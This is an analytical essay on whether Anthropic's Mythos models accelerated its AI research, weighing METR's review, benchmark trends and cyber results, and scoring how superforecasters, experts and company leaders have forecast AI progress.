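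Anthropic relied mostly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than on any of these, when it decided that Mythos did not meet the threshold. The officer thought that Mythos was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Automated tests could no longer support this view because Mythos did too well on them. Outside testers gave Mythos an unpublished machine-learning problem that involved five key insights. It rediscovered four, and Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement what Mythos found, though they noted that the problem was unusually easy to check.

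In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic held its conclusion with "less confidence than for any prior model".

Anthropic considered it unlikely that AI could double the pace of progress without either replacing many senior researchers or having extreme specialised abilities, which it expected to notice. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review that pointed out a similar gap in Anthropic's February risk report, which came out before Mythos. METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research, and that its staff survey was weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the February report relied substantially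 on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration.

### A second model, back on the old trend

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos. In the Opus 4.7 system card, it fitted a single line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the usual error.

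Opus 4.7 came out only seven weeks after Anthropic began using Mythos internally, so Mythos had hardly had time to speed up the company's research. If Mythos had doubled the pace of progress from its first day of use, the extra progress by then would have been about 1.9 points. With no speed-up, it would have been zero. The actual figure was 1.0, almost exactly halfway between the two, though some readers took it as a sign that Mythos was not speeding up research.

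Opus 4.7 is better evidence on whether progress had already been faster for months. If Anthropic had been improving all its models at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, Opus 4.7 should have scored about 6 points above the line. It scored lower than that, which counts against a speed-up across all models, unless most of the gains went into the larger model, Mythos, which reportedly belonged to a new tier above Opus. Because Opus 4.7 didn't set a record, its low score did not change the slope ratio.

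This left forecasters with three explanations for Mythos. It might have been an outlier that later models would not match. A larger model might have produced a step. Or the rate itself might have changed. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict for later models. This table shows how far above the old line Anthropic's best model should be under each one, with the third assuming a slope ratio of 1.9 from October 2025:

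| | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 5.8 | About 0 | About 0 |
| One-time step | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Lasting change of rate | 6 | 9 | 12 |

In April, all three fit the score. The slope ratio was therefore ambiguous evidence about whether the faster rate would last, and more careful analysis of the same scores could not have resolved the ambiguity.

Other signs of acceleration that spring had similar problems. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster. For example,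 if one company's revenue triples from 10 to 30 to 90 while another's rises tenfold from 1 to 10 to 100, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year and almost fivefold in the second. Todd saw that the important question was whether Anthropic could keep up its rate once it made up most of the total.

Others doubted that Mythos was far above the trend. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited a graph by Ramez Naam in which Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result, because the AECI relies mostly on internal benchmarks and the company warned that AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Without access to the internal tests, readers couldn't tell whether they had picked up real gains that public ones missed or Anthropic had been better at training for its own tests.

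### Was the leap real?

Cybersecurity benchmarks provided a check that depended less on Anthropic's own index. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen of them, most of which test how well a model can exploit known software flaws. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

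Many people had thought Mythos and GPT-5.5 were about equally good, and Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the version partners received in April. Also, many of the tests first used to compare the April version with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so they couldn't register the difference. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a much larger gap.

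The evidence is less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl and reported four false positives.

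There was a small early sign of the leap in exploitation. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Repeated sampling can detect such rare successes before a conventional test does. When Anthropic later made the task into a formal test, Mythos did far better, though almost all of its successful runs used the same two bugs.

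The cyber results made it much less likely that the leap at Mythos was a quirk of the AECI. They couldn't show whether the leap was a one-time jump or a lasting change in the rate of improvement, because the cyber index, too, had only one Mythos-class model at the time. They also provided no evidence about whether AI had caused the improvement.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

By the autumn, there was more evidence of a lasting change. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave the speed-up as 1.5 times or more.

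METR's staff investigated from 12 August to 29 October, with access to scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and about 15 interviews with key employees. They had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. They reasoned that research normally gets harder as the easy ideas run out and that progress depends heavily on computing power, so a marked speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs (German translation in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch).

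METR estimated a slope ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) from the AECI. It judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though only on well-specified tasks. METR's staff said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the interval because it also covers doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

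The three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October made it much clearer that the acceleration was a lasting change and not a one-time step. If Mythos had been a one-time step, these models should have stayed about 6 points above the old trend line, but they continued the steeper trend. The later models were new evidence, whereas the slope ratio of 1.9 doesn't independently confirm what the system card showed in April, because METR's data included Mythos itself.

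METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports.

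If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised it to about 1.7. Applying the same share to both ends of the interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, so it is unclear from METR's figures whether AI alone had doubled the pace of progress.

METR's findings also allow a rough test of the elasticities from April. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure that staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are the speed-ups that the formula s = u^e would predict:

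| Model in use | Self-reported gain in productivity | Speed-up at Anthropic's implied elasticity | Speed-up at Greenblatt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
| Mythos 5 | 6 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Best internal model | 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

METR's figures imply that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is closer to the prediction from Anthropic's elasticity. But people often overestimate how much their tools help them. If the true productivity gain was only fourfold, an elasticity of about 0.4 would fit better. Either way, the reported gain tripled between April and the autumn. So someone who accepted Anthropic's argument in April that uplift was too low to double the pace of progress should also have asked how fast uplift was growing.

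METR said its estimate could be too low if some growth rates had recently risen further, or if the index sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. The estimate could be too high if METR had given too little weight to causes other than AI or to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. METR also said Anthropic's growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

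### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine the redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement much more than METR thinks ideal.

The redactions make the cause of the speed-up harder to judge than its size. Readers can see the AECI trend and argue about where it bends. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so a reader who thinks AI's share is 40% cannot find out where METR's argument would fail. METR's staff expected the opposite conclusion, which makes the one they reached more credible than if they had expected it, although they still disagreed among themselves.

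Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". That analysis would help outsiders most if it gave the elasticity Anthropic uses and broke down the speed-up by cause, since outsiders can't check either organisation on those two points.

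Anthropic had published its own risk report in August. METR wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

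Anthropic soon changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the one to investors was about the direction of the company's research and the one in the system card was about a single model.

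### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam argues that such benchmark trends are weak evidence of how AI performs in real work. Using OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own AI use, he estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from the ECI to METR's time horizons would give tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

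Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. A constant gap would also not affect the rate of progress. If AI's time horizon in real work were always a thirtieth of its horizon on benchmarks, both would double equally often.

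Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. This seems to depend heavily on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's own estimates of its agents' success rates on tasks of two to four and four to eight hours gives the following horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
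|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The same improvement looks fast at 50% and slow at 80%. The October value at 80% matches Naam's adjusted figure partly by luck, because it extrapolates from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. The curve became flatter between March and October, so success depended less on task length. One possible reason is that agents on short tasks now fail mostly because of unclear instructions or broken tools, which can affect tasks of any length. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

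Naam is still right that 80% is a better guide than 50% to what people can safely leave to an AI. METR would probably accept much of his argument, since it limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and warned that the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers. The data he uses come from OpenAI and Google, so they can't show how fast Anthropic has progressed. Naam complains, with some justice, that Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

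He also raises two objections about the cause. He thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Catching up can steepen a company's trend even if the industry as a whole has not sped up. If the industry's best models improve by 14 points a year and a company that starts 8 points behind draws level within a year, the company gains 22 points, a slope ratio of about 1.6. This could explain some of the acceleration up to Mythos, but it is a much weaker explanation for the three later models, which Rodriguez describes as better than any the public has seen.

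The other objection draws on the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments and staff. Imas and Garicano's analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI, and outsiders can't decide between their explanation and METR's without the redacted data.

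### How clear was the evidence in April?

In April there was decent evidence that Mythos was well above Anthropic's previous trend, and Epoch AI's cyber index strengthened that evidence in June. People who dismissed the leap as hype misread this evidence, at least on exploiting software flaws, where a harder benchmark could distinguish Mythos from GPT-5.5.

It was unclear whether the faster rate would last, but Mythos's score was some evidence that it would. Suppose that before Mythos a forecaster gave a 10% chance to a lasting change of rate since the autumn, 10% to a one-time step and 80% to no change. Either kind of change would put Mythos about 6 points above the trend line, and it scored 5.8 points above. If scores typically fall within 3 points of their trend, which allows for Mythos's wide error bars, that score was only about 15% as likely with no change as with either change. The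 forecaster should then have raised her probability of a lasting change from 10% to 31%.

Opus 4.7 was a reason for her to lower this probability. If she thought faster research was as likely as not to show up in a smaller model, she should have ended at about 22%. The evidence from April should therefore have roughly doubled her probability. Announcing a new trend that month was overconfident, but ignoring the possibility because of Anthropic's four reasons gave those reasons too much weight.

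Outsiders had incomplete evidence about the cause. Anthropic had the interviews, the elasticity estimate and the record of how its staff used Mythos, but it published only its conclusions from them. Better analysis of the public data couldn't have replaced the missing evidence. Anthropic concluded in April that AI had not yet doubled its progress, and it may well have been right, since METR still put AI's contribution a little below a doubling in October.

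It was reasonable to miss the change in April, but ambiguity became a weaker excuse over the year. From July, insiders could more easily tell a one-time step from a lasting change as each new model finished training. Outsiders had to wait longer, but by late September Anthropic had publicly estimated that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Anyone who still thought in October that Anthropic's progress had not sped up had overlooked the company's published estimate.

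## How well have forecasters anticipated recent AI progress?

One missed acceleration is too little evidence to judge forecasters fairly. Since 2022 several groups have collected written AI forecasts, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare superforecasters, AI experts, the public and the leaders of AI companies. Most of them underestimated progress, though some well-known forecasts overestimated it.

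### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts in these fields or superforecasters from earlier geopolitical tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

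| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' a 1 in 500 chance. That 65-to-1 advantage would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four results depend on how fast language models improve. If they always happened together or not at all, the chances would be about 2% and 9%, and the experts' advantage would be about 4 to 1, which is probably closer to the truth.

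Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Superforecasters did better on climate technology, where everyone expected too much progress. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate than experts on climate but less accurate on AI. Educated members of the public did much worse than either group.

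Neither group's typical member beat a simple algorithm that extended the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such an algorithm. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that it beat the algorithm.

### Four forecasts for 2026

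The institute now also runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Several of the forecasts for the end of 2026 were overtaken early:

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
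|---|---|---|
| Longest software task done with 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert 14% | 33% or 53% by about the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%, above most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |

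The error in the time-horizon forecasts is the easiest to explain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. At the old doubling time of seven months, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is what the median expert predicted. At four months, the approximate doubling time since 2024, it would reach 6.4 hours. METR published its figure for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and it was already 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd did better with a forecast of 6 hours.

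The panel also predicted when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. From there, even growth at the old rate would reach eight hours in about September 2027, so their forecasts implied a sharp slowdown after 2026.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, provides noisier evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, four years ahead of that forecast. But a commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The best four earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A 95% interval for 5 out of 15 runs from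 12% to 62%, so that score alone doesn't prove the 14% forecast was too low. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, equivalent to 8 of 15 problems, which would make it clear that the forecast was too low.

The experts' forecasts for this test also seem to show the mistake with low scores that Todd found in his own. They predicted a rise from about 7% to 14% in one year and then to 33% over the next four years, which looks like fairly steady progress of 5 to 7 percentage points a year. In log-odds, the gain is 0.8 in the first year and then under 0.3 a year. A forecaster thinking in percentage points could have predicted this slowdown without intending to.

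Bettors on prediction markets were also cautious about FrontierMath. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 31% in November 2024. A similar Manifold market with a lower threshold, *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, stood at only 41% in October 2025. Todd had expected AI to score 97% in 2030, and it got close to that score more than three years early.

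Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The superforecasters' prediction of $90 billion implied that revenue would triple in a year, which matched growth in 2024 but was slower than growth in 2025.

### A group that got the benchmarks right

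A survey by the AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, shows that better forecasts were possible. Its 421 respondents predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
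| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

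Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the answer about 80% of the time on average, which is very good calibration. For revenue, they contained it only 58% of the time. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

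The respondents were not typical. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later predicted the benchmark results at least as well as those who expected it sooner, so close attention to the particular tests probably mattered more than a general belief in fast progress.

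Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to score less than 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Months earlier, the AI Digest group had forecast 40% by the end of 2025. The panel could therefore have made a much better forecast from public evidence.

### Company leaders and forecasts that were too fast

AI company leaders were the only group Todd found to be mostly too optimistic. He suggests that readers who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That is a generous standard, because a prediction would count as roughly right even if the event took three times as long as predicted. Leaders also rarely give probabilities, so nobody can score their predictions in the same way as a panel's.

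In March 2025, Anthropic made an unusually definite prediction. It told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubted this and gave its reasons in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The prediction can't be scored yet because the date has not passed.

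The companies' revenue forecasts were more cautious. According to Epoch AI, reports to investors suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026 and that Anthropic was projecting fourfold growth or less. If both had grown fourfold, their combined revenue would have reached $120 billion in December, but it was already at $105 billion by August. Budgets are meant to be conservative, so this doesn't prove that the companies' leaders were surprised.

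*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, was too fast on some questions and too slow on others. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in April 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of its speed (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In October, Todd estimated 70% to 90%. Naam thinks the scenario greatly overestimated the length of the tasks AI could do in real research. But it also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

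### A mathematics problem due in 2054

In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

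Nobody has formally validated the solution, and Todd notes that validation could take several years. Until then, it is only tentative evidence that the researchers were wrong. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so the case doesn't depend entirely on this proof, though those results also come from OpenAI.

A median date is also a poor guide to the near term. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. People gave fairly similar odds when asked directly about the next few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the LEAP experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. Todd gave 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

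Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One success is little evidence of skill, though, and the early signs were mixed. Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* gave a 37% chance that AI would solve two or more of a list of open problems by 1 May 2026. It solved one or none. Anyone who judged progress by that list in May would have had little reason to expect what OpenAI announced in September.

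### Cotra: a year's forecast in trouble after weeks

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest's survey. On 14 January 2026, she predicted what the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains how she made her forecast of AI time horizons for December. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because she wasn't sure whether the recent trend was really faster.

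At 2025's rate of one doubling about every four months, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours would have grown to about 50 by the end of 2026. Her forecast was much closer to the old trend, and the new one lay outside her range, so she in effect gave the recent rate less than a 20% chance of continuing. If she was torn between the two trends, a wider range would have expressed her uncertainty better than a slightly higher median.

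In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, which was already close to the bottom of her range for December, more than ten months away. But the estimate's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true value could have been barely above that of Opus 4.5 or already far beyond her forecast.

Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, though it was reliable on only four. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form computers can run). In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. To get there from 12 hours, it would have to double about every three and a half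 months.

She also doubted that the measure would still mean much by then. Most month-long software projects can be divided into shorter pieces, so an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

Her January forecast may never be scored precisely, because METR's original tasks can't reliably measure horizons much above 16 hours. Marcus pointed out that models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at an 80% success threshold. Forecasters therefore have good reason to ask about the 80% horizon as well, as the LEAP panel did.

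### Greenblatt: too fast, then too slow

Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose estimate of AI's effect on research speed differed from Anthropic's, at first made the opposite mistake and expected faster progress than occurred. Early in 2025, he saw good arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and starting much larger training runs. He thought a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August was plausible.

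It didn't happen. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about three hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the horizon's doubling time at 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He thought the speedup might be a one-time step at o3, with progress since then closer to the old rate.

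He therefore expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

At 170 days per doubling, a three-hour horizon in August 2025 would have grown to about six hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The very wide interval around that estimate includes six hours, but other models also stayed on the faster trend. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon plausible for August 2025. Models reached it about half a year after that date, just after he had stopped expecting anything like it.

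His first forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake, because he had called a very large jump only plausible. A year of larger training runs without a great leap gave him a better reason for caution after GPT-5 than one disappointing model alone. Still, one reader asked whether he was giving too much weight to one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Another, replying to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, expected the recent doubling time of about four months to continue without shortening further, which was close to what happened over the following months.

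Many others became less bullish during 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work, but it became clear that this wasn't really happening. This was a good reason to doubt that AI would soon do most jobs, but it wasn't a good reason to expect slower progress on mathematics and code.

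### Missed jumps or missed trends?

Most of the error in the time-horizon forecasts arose because forecasters didn't extend a trend that was already visible. The median LEAP expert predicted what the old rate would produce, although the rate had changed two years earlier. Even specialists compromised. Until the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland used a median doubling time of 5.5 months, halfway between the old rate's seven months and the new rate's four. Kokotajlo then moved to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

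Todd made the same compromise, which was reasonable in early 2025, when few models had followed the faster trend. By April 2026 many more had, and forecasting a return to the old rate required a specific reason to expect a slowdown. This looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, but the AI Digest's respondents and the reader who answered Greenblatt had expected fast progress.

FrontierMath is different because progress on it did speed up. By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score rose from 18.7% for o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that gain in log-odds would have given a forecast of 67% for the end of 2026, or 76% if o3 is dated by its release in April 2025 instead of its announcement the previous December. Either forecast would have been much closer than Todd's 32%, but still too low, because AI reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected errors in many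 of the problems that June, which probably explains part of the gain beyond the trend.

Revenue followed the same pattern. At the 2025 growth rate of 4.8-fold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have reached about $85 billion by August 2026 and $144 billion by December. It reached $105 billion by August, so growth sped up somewhat. But the superforecasters' December forecast of $90 billion would have been too low even without that acceleration. Todd admits that he gave too little weight to both the existing trend and further acceleration.

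These questions are too closely related to count as separate tests. If AI progress had returned to its old rate in 2025, nearly all the slow forecasts would have looked good, and Todd's review might have praised the superforecasters. The ranking of the groups therefore depends heavily on one underlying question. This ranking is decent evidence that superforecasters were too slow to recognise the new trend, but weak evidence that they will be too slow to recognise the next change. They are already revising their views. In the LEAP surveys, their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts' between 2025 and 2026.

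How accurate forecasters look also depends on the questions they are asked. Survey organisers tend to ask about new, hard benchmarks with scores so low that any surprise is almost certain to be upwards. These benchmarks also mostly cover mathematics and programming, on which companies train their models heavily. Forecasters look more accurate on broader questions. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

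## How should one forecast and act when a jump may be coming?

When it is unclear whether a faster trend will last, it is better to keep both the old and new trends in the forecast and give each a probability. Forecasters who were unsure about the faster trend of 2024 mostly averaged the old and new rates, so their forecasts would be wrong whichever trend continued.

### Forecasting with rival trends

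In January 2026 the best time horizon was about 5 hours. After a year, it would reach about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months (5 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 16), or 40 hours if it doubled every four months (5 × 2^3 = 40). The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 25 hours, close to the median of 24 that Cotra published that month. Reaching 25 hours would take a doubling about every five months, so a single forecast near 25 hours with a narrow range fits neither trend.

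A mixture forecast treats each trend as a separate hypothesis. A forecaster in January might have given 30% to the slow trend, 10% to a step, and 60% to the fast trend, which had held for nearly two years. If the step added eight months of progress at the fast rate, or two doublings, on top of the fast trend, the horizon would reach 160 hours. A step of this size is plausible, since Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. But nobody has a base rate for steps this small, so the 10% is a judgement.

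Progress also never follows a trend exactly. This table assumes that the horizon typically lands within a factor of 1.3 of the slow or the fast trend, and that the result of a step is uncertain by a factor of two:

| Time horizon after a year | Slow trend | Fast trend | Step | Mixture | Single forecast near 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 hours | 77% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 24% | 20% |
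| 20 to 30 hours | 21% | 13% | 1% | 14% | 56% |
| 30 to 60 hours | 1% | 80% | 7% | 49% | 24% |
| 60 to 100 hours | 0% | 6% | 17% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Over 100 hours | 0% | Under 0.1% | 75% | 8% | 0% |

More than half of the single forecast's probability lies between 20 and 30 hours, compared with 14% of the mixture's. If the horizon turned out to be 25 hours, the single forecast would score much better, because it gave values around there about five times as much probability. At 40 hours the mixture would score better, having given values around there three times as much probability. The single forecast gave almost no probability to a horizon of 160 hours.

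The forecaster should publish the whole distribution. The mixture has a median of 36 hours and an 80% range of 15 to 69 hours, but someone who read only those numbers wouldn't know that she considers 16 hours more likely than 25.

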